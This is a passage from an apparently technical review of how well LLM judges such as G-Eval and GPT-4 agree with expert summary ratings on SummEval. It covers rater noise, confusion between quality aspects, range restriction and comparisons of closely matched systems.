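Elangovan and colleagues' results allow a partial check of the formula. Against the median of the three experts, G-Eval had a rho of 0.53 for both coherence and relevance. Against a single expert, whose ratings are noisier, it had a rho between 0.42 and 0.47. From 0.53, the formula predicts 0.44 for coherence and 0.41 for relevance, which is close. The method of combining scores also matters. When averages replaced medians for both the experts and the judge, rho rose to 0.57 for coherence and 0.59 for relevance.

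The corrected figure estimates how well the judge would agree with the average of a very large number of similar experts. That is a reasonable target if the experts differ only through slips and changes of mood. But two experts can also disagree about relevance because they want different things from a summary, and averaging more of them would then produce a compromise that doesn't match any particular expert's preferences. If all three experts make the same mistake, such as overlooking a subtle factual error, the formula counts it as part of the true score.

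Correcting for unreliability also can't make up for the wrong choice of raters. Cong and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.859 for the quality estimates from all eight people and 0.948 for those from the 17 judges. Correcting their rho of 0.371 for both raises it only to 0.41. The crowd workers were consistent enough to make the combined ratings look reliable, even though they were rating something other than summary quality.

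### How noise can flatter a judge

Because of attenuation, published correlations understate how good the judges are. Elangovan and colleagues warn that researchers can also overstate it when they compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other.

If two people answer yes or no to 100 questions and disagree on 60, they agree on 40%. A coin toss will agree with either person on about 50%, so it appears to match people better than they match each other. Whenever the two disagree, any answer must match one of them. Elangovan and colleagues simulated this with random labels on two-way and three-way scales, and the random labels looked worse only as the share of consistent human labels grew.

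The attenuation formula shows why. Two experts with a reliability of R correlate with each other at R, because both sets of ratings contain noise. A judge without noise correlates with either expert at r × √R, where r is its true correlation, because only the expert's ratings contain noise. The judge therefore matches the correlation between experts once r reaches √R. That requires a true correlation of 0.90 if R is 0.81, but only 0.63 if R is 0.40, as it is for relevance in SummEval. With R still at 0.40, 0.49 is enough if the judge is compared with the average of three experts while the experts are compared with one another individually.

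Elangovan and colleagues recommend sorting the items by how well people agreed. These are their results for G-Eval on SummEval, with rho calculated from the median scores:

| Aspect and summaries | Alpha among experts | Alpha, G-Eval and experts | Rho, G-Eval and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, all | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Coherence, experts unanimous | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Coherence, three different scores | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
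| Relevance, all | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Relevance, experts unanimous | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Relevance, three different scores | −0.09 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

When the experts gave three different scores, G-Eval seems to agree with them better than they agree with each other, but its agreement is far lower than theirs when they were unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the apparent match between machines and people is largely an illusion created by noisy labels.

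Part of this contrast comes from the sorting, because choosing unanimous cases fixes the experts' alpha at 1. Alpha also falls when a judge uses the scale differently from the experts, which rho does not. Mistral Large 2, another of the judges they tested, for example, never gave a 1 for coherence and hardly ever gave a 5, though the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of the summaries.

The last column is the most relevant to the published figures. There, rho is highest where the experts were unanimous, as expected if noise in the ratings lowers the correlation (attenuation). The rise to 0.69 for relevance probably exaggerates this effect, because experts agree most often on very good and very bad summaries, which are the easiest to rank. Still, nothing in these results suggests that disagreement among the experts has inflated G-Eval's 0.514. Such disagreement can make 0.514 look better only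 when someone compares it with a low figure for human agreement.

### One human rater as a yardstick

A fairer comparison measures one person and the judge against the same ratings. Bavaresco and colleagues did this for the JUDGE-BENCH datasets that include individual ratings, by correlating a randomly chosen person's rating of each item with the average across all raters. On NewsRoom, a set of news summaries rated by non-experts, the single rater reached a rho of 0.62 and GPT-4o reached 0.59. On QAGS, where people marked whether summaries were factually consistent, the single rater reached 0.74 and GPT-4o reached 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement for categories.

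The comparison favours the person over the model, because the person's own rating is part of the average. Even if three raters' scores were uncorrelated, each would correlate at about 0.58 (1/√3) with the average of the three. GPT-4o's 0.59 was not inflated in this way, so on NewsRoom the model probably predicted the group's opinion better than one more crowd worker would have.

Bavaresco and colleagues give no such point of comparison for SummEval. Six models scored between 0.19 and 0.54, and GPT-4o scored only 0.35. This may be partly because 13% of GPT-4o's answers were not valid ratings, and the researchers replaced them with random ones.

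Calderon and colleagues report that the SummEval experts' ratings, over all four aspects together, had an average Pearson correlation of 0.74 with each other, compared with GPT-4o's 0.54. But the experts, unlike the model, had seen each other's scores before settling on their own, so every comparison that uses the published expert ratings holds the model to a higher standard. Most of the models passed the test for replacing an expert on coherence and relevance, where the experts disagreed most, but failed it on consistency and fluency.

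The newest models come closer. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, propose a test that takes three human ratings of each item, swaps one of them for the model's, and recalculates alpha for the whole panel. If the model is as good as a typical rater, alpha should hardly fall. On 300 items from SummEval, the human panel had an alpha of 0.60. With one rating swapped, it was:

| Model | Alpha of the mixed panel |
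|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.52 |
| Six open-weight models | 0.28–0.51 |

In a panel of two people and one model, two of the three pairs include the model. An alpha of 0.65 therefore implies that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the people at roughly 0.68, compared with 0.60 between the two people. The same arithmetic gives about 0.51 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

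Omar and colleagues accept a model if it raises disagreement by no more than 10% over the level among humans. Human disagreement is 0.40 here, so disagreement in the mixed panel can be at most 0.44, which means agreement must be at least about 0.56. The two GPT models and all the open-weight ones fall below that limit. The three Gemini models are above it on average, but to pass they must also stay above it in at least 95% of the bootstrap samples.

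Elangovan and colleagues' warning applies to this test too, because a model can raise a panel's alpha simply by being less noisy than the person it replaces. Lower noise is an advantage for someone who wants a steady estimate of what experts would say on average. Omar and colleagues found that random answers could pass only where human alpha was below about 0.1, and SummEval's alpha is well above that.

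## Which qualities are rated, and whether the model tells them apart

An average correlation over SummEval's four aspects can hide that a judge agrees with the experts well about facts but badly about grammar, or the reverse. Even a high correlation for one aspect doesn't show that the judge measured that aspect, because summaries that are good in one way tend to be good in others.

### Coefficients for each aspect

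Microsoft later rewrote G-Eval's prompts to suit texts other than news and improved the program that extracts the scores. Microsoft's *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts* gives results for the new prompts with two versions of GPT-4 that have different input length limits. The table shows rho for these results and for the main studies of 2023. The figures from Shen and colleagues are pooled coefficients for 12 systems, and those from Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues are summary-level coefficients for 16 systems.

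| Study | Judge or metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.547 |
| Liu and colleagues | G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 |
| Microsoft | Revised prompts, GPT-4 (8k) | 0.514 | 0.522 | 0.540 | 0.490 |
| Microsoft | Revised prompts, GPT-4 (32k) | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.499 | 0.492 |
| Wang and colleagues | ChatGPT, 100-point scale | 0.451 | 0.432 | 0.380 | 0.439 |
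| Wang and colleagues | ChatGPT, stars | 0.470 | 0.419 | 0.353 | 0.428 |
| Shen and colleagues | ChatGPT, reason-then-score | 0.388 | 0.423 | 0.285 | 0.448 |
| Shen and colleagues | ChatGPT, multiple choice | 0.424 | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.384 |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-4, reason-then-score | 0.427 | 0.556 | 0.498 | 0.448 |
| Liu and colleagues | UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 |
| Liu and colleagues | ROUGE-1 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 |

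With the original prompts, GPT-4 agreed with human raters least on fluency. With Microsoft's revised prompts, it agreed with them most on fluency, where the correlation rose by 0.085, while the correlation for coherence fell by 0.068. The published averages, 0.514 and 0.516, are too close to reveal these changes. About half of the gain in fluency disappeared with the version of GPT-4 that accepts longer texts, so some of these shifts may be mostly noise.

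Each of the four aspects has the highest correlation with human ratings for at least one LLM judge in the table, so none is consistently the easiest for a language model to rate. GPT-4's correlations are on average roughly 0.1 higher than those of the earlier OpenAI models, but the results differ between studies on which aspects account for this gain. In the G-Eval results, the gain is largest for relevance (0.162) and only 0.031 for fluency, whereas Shen and colleagues found a gain of 0.213 for fluency and none for relevance.

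G-Eval's lead over UniEval also varies by quality. G-Eval with GPT-4 is ahead by 0.121 on relevance and 0.061 on consistency, but the two are practically level on coherence and fluency.

The contrasts are sharper among the newer models that Larionov and colleagues tested with G-Eval's prompts. These figures are Kendall's tau:

| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
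| DeepSeek R1 | 0.381 | 0.565 | 0.157 | 0.303 | 0.351 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.462 | 0.331 | 0.356 | 0.446 | 0.399 |
| R1 Qwen 32B | 0.293 | 0.540 | 0.281 | 0.304 | 0.355 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.372 | 0.449 | 0.348 | 0.404 | 0.393 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.487 | 0.293 | 0.284 | 0.437 | 0.375 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 0.482 | 0.242 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.337 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.321 | 0.430 | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.346 |

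If there were no ties, R1's tau of 0.565 for consistency would mean that it orders about 78% of pairs as the experts do. Its tau of 0.157 for fluency would mean about 58%, where chance would give 50%. R1 and o3-mini have similar averages, but R1 is much better on consistency and o3-mini on coherence and fluency. A publisher who wanted to catch factual errors would do better with R1 than with V3, even though V3 has the highest average of the models tested.

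A study that reports only one aspect can make the same judge look better or worse, depending on the aspect. For instance, a result for coherence alone shouldn't be compared with another study's average over four aspects.

### When most summaries score near the top

The experts gave most systems nearly full marks for consistency and fluency, so correlations with a judge's scores are hard to interpret on these two aspects because the summaries differ so little.

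Suppose every expert gives 15 of an article's 16 summaries a 5 for consistency, and the remaining one contains a factual error. A judge that gives decimal scores puts the faulty summary last and the other 15 in some order. This ranking contradicts none of the human ratings, yet the judge's rho for this article is only 0.42 and its tau-b 0.35, because both coefficients fall when the judge makes distinctions that people did not. If the judge had given each of the other 15 a 5, both would be 1. The decimal judge's result also depends entirely on where it ranks the faulty summary. If it had placed that summary eighth from the bottom, rho would have been 0.03.

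Small errors by the experts also affect the rankings more here. If one of the three experts gives a flawless summary a 4 instead of a 5, its average falls to 4.67 and it ranks below every summary with full marks. The same error would move it past fewer summaries on coherence, where scores are more spread out.

The choice of coefficient matters more when ratings are this lopsided. Pearson's r depends on the size of the differences between scores, so a few very bad summaries can raise it if the judge also scores them very low. With ChatGPT on the 100-point scale, Wang and colleagues found an r of 0.512 and a Spearman's rho of 0.432 for consistency, but almost identical values for coherence (0.456 and 0.451). The GPT-4 judge in Shen and colleagues' study had an r of 0.600 and a rho of 0.498 for fluency.

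A modest rho for fluency is therefore weak evidence that a model judges grammar badly. But the crowding of human ratings at the top of the scale can't explain why R1 did so much worse on fluency than V3, since both were compared with the same ratings.

### Measuring one aspect through another

Human ratings of the four aspects correlate with each other. A strong system tends to write summaries that are both fluent and relevant, and a weak one tends to fail at both. Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria*, calculated tau between the experts' ratings of each pair of aspects, using the version of SummEval with 17 systems:

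| Aspects | Systems' averages | Single summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence and relevance | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Fluency and relevance | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Consistency and fluency | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Coherence and fluency | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Consistency and relevance | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Coherence and consistency | 0.28 | 0.24 |

So a judge can correlate with fluency ratings without paying any attention to fluency. If it measures only relevance, then in the simplest case

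r(judge, fluency) = r(judge, relevance) × r(relevance, fluency)

If human ratings of relevance and fluency correlate at 0.8, a judge that measures only relevance, with an r of 0.7, would still appear to measure fluency with an r of 0.56.

The table allows a rough check on how much of GPT-4's agreement could be of this kind. By the formula for normally distributed scores, the single-summary taus correspond to an r of about 0.74 between relevance and coherence, 0.38 between relevance and consistency, and 0.32 between relevance and fluency. Multiplying by G-Eval's 0.547 for relevance gives 0.40, 0.21 and 0.18. These are too low, because random error in the relevance ratings weakens both correlations. Dividing by a reliability of 0.67, a plausible value for three experts rating relevance, corrects for this:

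| Aspect | Expected from relevance alone | G-Eval with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0.582 |
| Consistency | 0.31 | 0.507 |
| Fluency | 0.26 | 0.455 |

On this estimate, GPT-4's scores must reflect something about facts and about sentences that relevance doesn't capture. Its coherence figure is the best of the four but also the doubtful one, because a judge that looked only at relevance could have got about the same. This is plausible because one of the evaluation steps in G-Eval's coherence prompt is to check for the article's key points. The estimate is crude, though, because it mixes pooled ratings with a summary-level coefficient and the ratings are far from normally distributed.

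The risk is greater at the system level, where most of the correlations between aspects are much higher.

### Corrupted summaries that the metrics missed

Ernst and colleagues tested for this problem directly, on older metrics rather than LLM judges. They took the metric with the highest system-level tau for each aspect in SummEval. These were ROUGE-3, which counts shared runs of three words, for consistency (tau 0.71), METEOR for fluency (0.61), and CHRF for coherence (0.40). All three compare a summary's wording with that of a reference, so there was little reason to expect them to measure anything but relevance.

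They then damaged the summaries in ways that should ruin one aspect and mostly spare the rest:

- For fluency, they put every verb into its dictionary form, as in "Paul Merson have restart his row".
- For coherence, they shuffled the sentences.
- For consistency, they replaced the names of people with other names from the same article.

The test corrupted one system's summaries at a time, recalculated the ranking, and checked whether that system fell below any system that had originally scored significantly lower. None of the 17 systems did with the fluency and coherence corruptions, but two did when names were swapped.

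People did notice the damage. Ernst and colleagues used 20 articles to compare nine corrupted systems with undamaged ones that the metric had ranked at least six places lower. The raters never preferred the ungrammatical summaries. They chose the undamaged system in 73% of comparisons for coherence and 62% for consistency. Ernst and colleagues conclude that all nine corrupted systems should have ranked lower, which slightly overstates the result because one of the consistency comparisons ended 50–50.

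A tau of 0.61 with fluency ratings, then, came from a metric that could not tell "has restarted" from "have restart". To find out where such correlations came from, Ernst and colleagues recalculated them among summaries that were about equally good on another aspect:

1. Choose an aspect to hold fixed, such as relevance.
2. Sort all 1,700 summaries into five groups by their human score for it, rounded to a whole number.
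3. Within each group, correlate the metric with the human ratings of a different aspect.
4. Average the five results, giving larger groups more weight.

When the researchers held relevance fixed, the relevance-type metrics' correlations with the other aspects nearly always fell. The median change was 82% for coherence, 72% for fluency and 66% for consistency. When the researchers held one of those aspects fixed instead, the metrics' correlations with relevance changed by only 8% to 18%.

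That asymmetry is persuasive because a fall alone would be weak evidence. Any correlation tends to shrink within a group of similar summaries, but that effect should have lowered the correlation for relevance too. The method may still overcorrect for coherence, because coherence and relevance overlap so much in the human ratings that holding one constant also removes some real variation in the other.

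Partial correlation is a quicker way to ask the same question. With J for the judge, F for fluency and R for relevance,

r(JF·R) = [r(JF) − r(JR) × r(FR)] / √[ (1 − r(JR)²)(1 − r(FR)²) ]

If a judge's scores correlate at 0.50 with fluency and 0.60 with relevance, and the two aspects correlate at 0.70, the judge's correlation with fluency falls to 0.14 after controlling for relevance. Ernst and colleagues found the same pattern using this measure, called partial correlation, which assumes that the relations are linear. Any study that publishes its judge's scores beside SummEval's ratings could report it.

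### Judges that confuse criteria

Unlike ROUGE, an LLM judge is told which aspect of a summary to grade. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges follow that instruction. On SummEval, GPT-3.5's scores for one aspect sometimes correlated better with the experts' ratings of another aspect than with their ratings of the same one. Its scores for the four aspects also correlated with each other more strongly than the experts' did. GPT-4 agreed better with the experts, with an average r of 0.632 compared with 0.515 for GPT-3.5, but seemed to mix up the aspects even more.

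The correlations between aspects are weaker evidence than they look, because they would make the model seem to confuse the aspects more than people do even if it didn't. Hu and colleagues averaged 20 answers per score, which removes most of the random error from the model's scores but not from the experts'. If two aspects truly correlate at 0.70, human ratings with a reliability of 0.70 will correlate at only 0.49, while nearly error-free model scores will correlate at almost 0.70.

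Their main experiment avoids this problem by damaging texts on purpose. They read about 300 papers and clearly defined 11 aspects. They then altered each of 1,000 good texts, 400 of them summaries of news or dialogue, in 18 ways, such as adding spelling mistakes or contradicting the source. GPT-4 made most of the changes, using human-written examples. Forty people rated a sample to confirm which aspects each change should affect, and with the most detailed definitions their judgements matched the intended effects 94.4% of the time.

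The undamaged texts scored around 5 out of 5. The table shows how many points GPT-3.5 deducted, on average, for the damaged versions. Faithfulness corresponds roughly to SummEval's consistency, and informativeness to relevance.

| Change to the text | Fluency | Coherence | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Statements that contradict the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.49 | 2.52 |
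| Added details that the source doesn't support | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| A sentence deleted | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

GPT-3.5's ratings keep spelling fairly separate from factual accuracy. But contradicting the source lowered a text's fluency score by 2.80 points, although the sentences were still grammatical. Putting the sentences in the wrong order, which should hurt coherence most, lowered the coherence score by only 0.15 points. Reordering may do little harm in a text of only a few sentences, but the human raters still thought it should lower the score.

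GPT-4 was better at lowering the score for the right aspect and worse at leaving the other scores unchanged. Prometheus, a smaller open model trained specifically for grading, did worst at both.

GPT-3.5 behaved almost the same whether the prompt gave a detailed description of the aspect or only its name, though the name alone led to somewhat more confusion. It was oversensitive to grammar and contradictions even when the criterion was left blank. Hu and colleagues also told the model to consider only the stated aspect, to list the relevant faults before scoring, and to check its evaluation afterwards. Each of these instructions helped slightly in some cases but not in general.

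These models are now old, and the evidence on newer ones comes from other tasks. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on small edits to texts in four domains. The judges scored 0.945 for ignoring style changes that shouldn't matter, but only 0.319 for responding to changes that should. They often detected edits that broadened a claim, but largely missed edits that made a claim more certain. Such a judge would give very stable scores for consistency but still miss a summary's change from "may" to "will".

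Human raters also confuse aspects. Testing researchers call this the halo effect, where one overall impression influences ratings that should be separate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay scoring, after removing the part that comes from real differences in quality. The 12 LLM judges averaged 0.264, compared with 0.148 for trained human raters, but the human figure combines one group with almost no halo and another with about as much as the models. A further comparison on two sets of essays gave the opposite result, and no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters.

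### One aspect, several definitions

Some of the mismatch comes from the researchers. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, compared the instructions for rating fluency that SummEval's human raters received with those that three studies gave to LLM judges:

| Rater | Definition of fluency | Scale | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval's human raters | well-written, grammatical sentences | 1–5 | five summaries side by side |
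| G-Eval | grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure | 1–3 | one at a time |
| Wang and colleagues' ChatGPT | SummEval's wording, with "disfluency" as the lowest grade | stars or 100 points | one at a time |
| Judge in a third study | none | 1–10, or a choice between two | one at a time, or in pairs |

Chehbouni and colleagues object to "disfluency" because the word normally refers to interruptions in speech. More broadly, they argue that a correlation with human ratings shows only convergent validity, meaning that a new measure agrees with an established one. It doesn't show discriminant validity, which requires that a measure of fluency not track a different quality, such as relevance.

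It is hard to say how much the different definitions matter. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that models rely mostly on the name of the aspect, so the wording of its definition would make little difference. Microsoft's results suggest otherwise, but Microsoft changed both the prompts and the program that extracts the scores. The three-point scale can't be the only reason for G-Eval's low figure for fluency, because Microsoft kept that scale and got its best result on fluency.

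SummEval's definitions aren't always clear either. For consistency, raters are asked whether the summary reproduces "all facts accurately". A rater who took this literally could take points off for leaving something out, which belongs under relevance. In an example from Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT's comment on a summary's consistency mentions "minor inaccuracies and omissions". Dai and colleagues point out that another well-known definition of factual consistency excludes personal and social statements, so two studies can use the same term and judge the same summary differently.

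### Whether an overall ranking is enough

A judge's failure to tell the aspects apart clearly may not matter much to someone who only wants to know which summary or system is better overall. Yamamoto and Kuroki's correlations of about 0.7 with combined scores give this some support. So do the experts' own ratings, in which coherence and relevance have a tau of 0.69 across systems and so order about 85% of pairs of systems the same way.

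Coherence and consistency, however, have a tau of only 0.28. The two scores rank the systems in opposite order for about 36% of pairs, or 49 of the 136 pairs among 17 systems. For those pairs, which system is better overall depends on how much weight each aspect gets, and that depends on how the summaries will be used. Dai and colleagues note that bullet-point summaries get low marks for coherence but may be fine on a news website, where a factual error would be far more serious.

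A judge that gives one overall score chooses the weights itself. Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 for overall quality, and the points it took off indicate what those weights were:

| Change to the text | Points off overall quality |
|---|---|
| Statements that contradict the source | 3.09 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1.70 |
| Added details that the source doesn't support | 0.39 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.12 |
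| A sentence deleted | 0.10 |
| An invented continuation at the end | 0.04 |

Few editors would weigh these errors this way. Contradictions rightly lowered scores the most, but spelling mistakes lowered them over four times as much as unsupported details did, and an invented ending barely lowered them at all. A ranking based on such scores would be adequate for weeding out systems that garble their sentences or contradict the article, but a poor way to choose between two fluent systems when one of them makes things up.

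Newer judges may weigh these faults more sensibly, and this takes little work to check. Dai and colleagues recommend testing an evaluation method on summaries with deliberate errors before comparing its scores with human ratings. The test can focus on errors that matter for the intended use, and it needs far fewer human ratings than a benchmark like SummEval.

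## What happens when the systems are close in quality

Choosing between two good systems is harder for a judge than most of what it has to do on SummEval. Shen and colleagues list expert scores for the 12 abstractive systems, averaged over the four aspects, that range from 3.09 for Improve-abs to 4.57 for BART. Such a wide range raises the correlation without making the judge any better.

### Why a wide range of quality raises the correlation

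Suppose a judge's score follows the human score in a straight line, plus a random error that is equally large for good and bad summaries. Pearson's r then depends on how big the differences in quality are compared with the error. If a researcher keeps only summaries of similar quality, the differences shrink but the error doesn't, so r falls. Statisticians call this range restriction. With u for the new standard deviation of the human scores divided by the old one,

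r(new) = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

If r is 0.5, halving the spread lowers it to 0.25/√(0.75 + 0.0625), or about 0.28. With normally distributed scores, the judge would then order about 59% of pairs correctly, down from about 67%. Doubling the spread instead would raise r to 0.76.

The correlation falls more steeply when the human ratings contain random error, because that error also doesn't shrink when the spread of true quality does. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.70 and the spread of true quality halves, a correlation of 0.5 drops to about 0.21.

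A few weak systems can account for most of the spread in average scores. In the consistency ratings, ten of the 12 abstractive systems average 4.25 or more, while GPT-2 averages 3.40 and Improve-abs 3.27. Leaving out those two would cut the standard deviation of the systems' averages from 0.58 to 0.21. A system-level r of 0.9 would then fall to 0.60, according to the range-restriction formula.

Pairs of very unequal quality hardly test a judge. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), four small open models compared summaries from a language model with summaries from four older methods that copy sentences from the article. Three judges chose the language model's summary every time, and the fourth did so at least 97% of the time. If people have the same preference, a benchmark full of such pairs would show almost perfect agreement without showing whether the judges can rank two language models.

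Some studies of other tasks account for the range of quality. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* took the answers for human rating from the bottom, middle and top thirds of the judges' scores, and cautions that this wider range raises agreement. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the narrow range within a single band of scores lowers correlations.

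A correlation measured on summaries of widely varying quality is suitable for someone who wants to weed out bad summaries, because they will see a similarly wide range in practice. But it overstates how well the LLM judge will agree with human raters when the choice is between two good systems.

### Neighbours in the ranking

Shen and colleagues tested this on SummEval. Besides comparing all 66 pairs of systems, they ranked the 12 systems by their average human score and paired each one with the next one down, which gave 11 closer pairs. Subtracting these from the full set leaves 55 easier ones. The table shows how many pairs each judge or metric decided as the experts did, averaged over the four aspects:

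| Judge or metric | All 66 pairs | 11 neighbouring pairs | Other 55 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, reason-then-score | 58.5 (89%) | 7.0 (64%) | 51.5 (94%) |
| ChatGPT, multiple choice | 57.0 (86%) | 6.75 (61%) | 50.25 (91%) |
| GPT-4, reason-then-score | 56.0 (85%) | 6.75 (61%) | 49.25 (90%) |
| BARTScore, also trained on paraphrases | 51.5 (78%) | 7.0 (64%) | 44.5 (81%) |
| ROUGE-1 | 44.75 (68%) | 3.75 (34%) | 41.0 (75%) |

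ChatGPT beats BARTScore only on the easier pairs. On neighbouring systems the two are equally accurate, and neither does much better than chance. A coin toss would get about 5.5 of the 11 pairs right, and seven or more about 27% of the time. Shen and colleagues put chance at 3.67 because they count a tie as a third possible outcome, but two systems rarely tie exactly over 100 articles.

ChatGPT did no better when it saw both summaries at once and chose between them. Shen and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, and ChatGPT agreed with the experts on 6.5 of the 11 pairs.

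Not all of these failures occur because the systems are close in quality. The neighbours differ by a median of 0.07 points, but the gap is 0.02 between BART and Pegasus and 0.49 between GPT-2 and Improve-abs. Two systems with similar averages can also be far apart on one aspect. For coherence, the experts gave GPT-2 an average of 3.63 and a system called Bottom-Up 2.73, while GPT-4 gave them 2.99 and 4.05, so it clearly misjudged a large difference. GPT-2's summaries contained many factual errors, which may have lowered the coherence scores GPT-4 gave them. Shen and colleagues quote one case where GPT-4 lowered a coherence score partly because the summary got a name wrong.

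In other pairs, the experts hardly had a preference. In 28 of the 44 comparisons (11 pairs on four aspects each), their scores split the 100 articles 55 to 45 or closer. A different 100 articles could easily have reversed many of these results. So 64% understates how well ChatGPT would match a more certain human ranking, and a wrong choice between two systems that people can barely tell apart does little harm.

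### Less agreement on better systems

Shen and colleagues also asked whether a judge agrees with people equally well on strong and weak systems. They measured this in three steps:

1. For each system, correlate the judge's scores with the experts' scores over its 100 summaries.
2. Take the system's average human score as a measure of its quality.
3. Correlate the results of the first two steps across the 12 systems.

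They call the result a meta-correlation. A value near 0 means that agreement doesn't depend on quality, and a negative value means that the judge agrees less with people on better systems. For GPT-4's relevance scores it was −0.958. These are the three systems with the lowest relevance and the three with the highest:

| System | Experts' average | GPT-4's average | Rho within the system |
|---|---|---|---|
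| Improve-abs | 3.15 | 3.87 | 0.500 |
| GPT-2 | 3.30 | 3.47 | 0.479 |
| Bottom-Up | 3.38 | 4.62 | 0.510 |
| T5 | 4.23 | 4.97 | 0.210 |
| BART | 4.25 | 4.95 | 0.143 |
| Pegasus | 4.26 | 4.96 | 0.005 |

The third column suggests an explanation, since GPT-4 gave the best systems almost full marks. If the scores were whole numbers, Pegasus's average of 4.96 means that at least 96 of its 100 summaries got a 5. GPT-4 then barely ranked them, and the rho of 0.005 depends on four summaries at most. Shen and colleagues took a single answer per summary. Averaging many answers, as G-Eval does, might have recovered some of the differences.

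Range restriction probably contributes too. ChatGPT's meta-correlation was −0.811 for consistency and −0.748 for fluency, where the experts gave most systems nearly full marks. It was only −0.042 for coherence, where their scores had more room to vary. Shen and colleagues suspect biases in neural models instead, because ROUGE had no significant negative meta-correlation. But ROUGE agreed so little with the experts to begin with that its agreement had little room to fall.

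Shen and colleagues acknowledge that twelve systems are few for this kind of analysis. A rho across 12 points has to be beyond about ±0.59 to be significant at the 5% level, so GPT-4's result for coherence (−0.531) and ChatGPT's for relevance (−0.559) are not significant. The −0.958 is also the most extreme value they report, so luck probably contributed to it. The three best systems, T5, BART and Pegasus, were all trained on general text first, so GPT-4 might have trouble with their style rather than their quality. But this can't fully explain the result, because the correlation across the other nine systems is still −0.92.

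The meta-correlation concerns only how well a judge tells one system's better summaries from its worse ones. A judge could fail at this for Pegasus and still correctly place Pegasus far above Improve-abs.

As a stopgap, Shen and colleagues suggest scoring each system with both of their prompts and trusting the scores only if the two sets correlate. When ChatGPT's two sets of scores agreed more with each other, its reason-then-score ratings also tended to agree more with the experts on consistency (rho 0.685) and fluency (0.727). The correlation was much weaker for relevance (0.168), so the check was no use there.

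### When two scores are nearly the same

People who use an automatic score often want to know whether a small gain means that a system has improved. Deutsch and colleagues (2022) surveyed recent summarisation papers and found an average reported gain of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on CNN/DailyMail. They then recalculated the system-level tau using only pairs of systems whose scores differed by 0.5 points or less.

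On SummEval, ROUGE-1's tau fell from 0.45 for all pairs to 0.08 for the close ones, which means it ordered about 54% of the close pairs as people did. REALSumm, another set of human-rated CNN/DailyMail summaries, covers 25 systems, and there the tau fell from 0.73 to 0. BERTScore did better on SummEval, with a tau of 0.42 on the closest fifth of pairs, compared with 0.77 on all of them.

A fifth of SummEval's pairs is only 24, so these estimates are rough, and Deutsch and colleagues warn that the human ratings may not be precise enough to separate such similar systems. Some fall in the tau was also inevitable, because picking the pairs that a metric scores as nearly equal leaves out those with the widest score gaps, and any imperfect metric does worse on the rest. How low the tau fell is still useful to know, since the typical published gain was the same size as the score gaps in these pairs.

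Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, applied the same method to LLM evaluators. Their study concerns general chatbots, not summaries. The human ranking came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. AlpacaEval, the best known of the eight evaluators, has an LLM compare each chatbot's answers to 805 prompts with those of one fixed model, and reports how often the chatbot wins. For each evaluator, the researchers set the margin at about the gain that recent papers typically report:

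| Evaluator | Tau, all pairs | Margin in points | Tau, pairs within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 0.869 | 2 | 0.196 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 2 | 0.076 |
| MT-bench | 0.788 | 0.5 | 0.349 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 2 | 0.207 |

Ignoring ties, the share of pairs that AlpacaEval orders correctly falls from about 93% to about 60% as the chatbots get closer in quality. The decline is gradual, with a tau of 0.730 for chatbots within 10 points of each other and 0.517 for those within 5. A large lead on AlpacaEval is therefore still evidence that one chatbot is better, but a lead of one or two points is very weak evidence.

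The drop in correlation is about the same for an LLM that compares chatbots as for a formula that counts shared words, as one would expect if the drop comes mostly from the narrow range of quality. This makes it likely that LLM judges of summaries show the same drop, and the 11 neighbouring pairs suggest that they do.

### Summaries that language models write

The systems in SummEval are older than the language models people now use for summarising. Newer summaries are more alike in quality. A further problem is that the judge may be grading text from a model much like itself.

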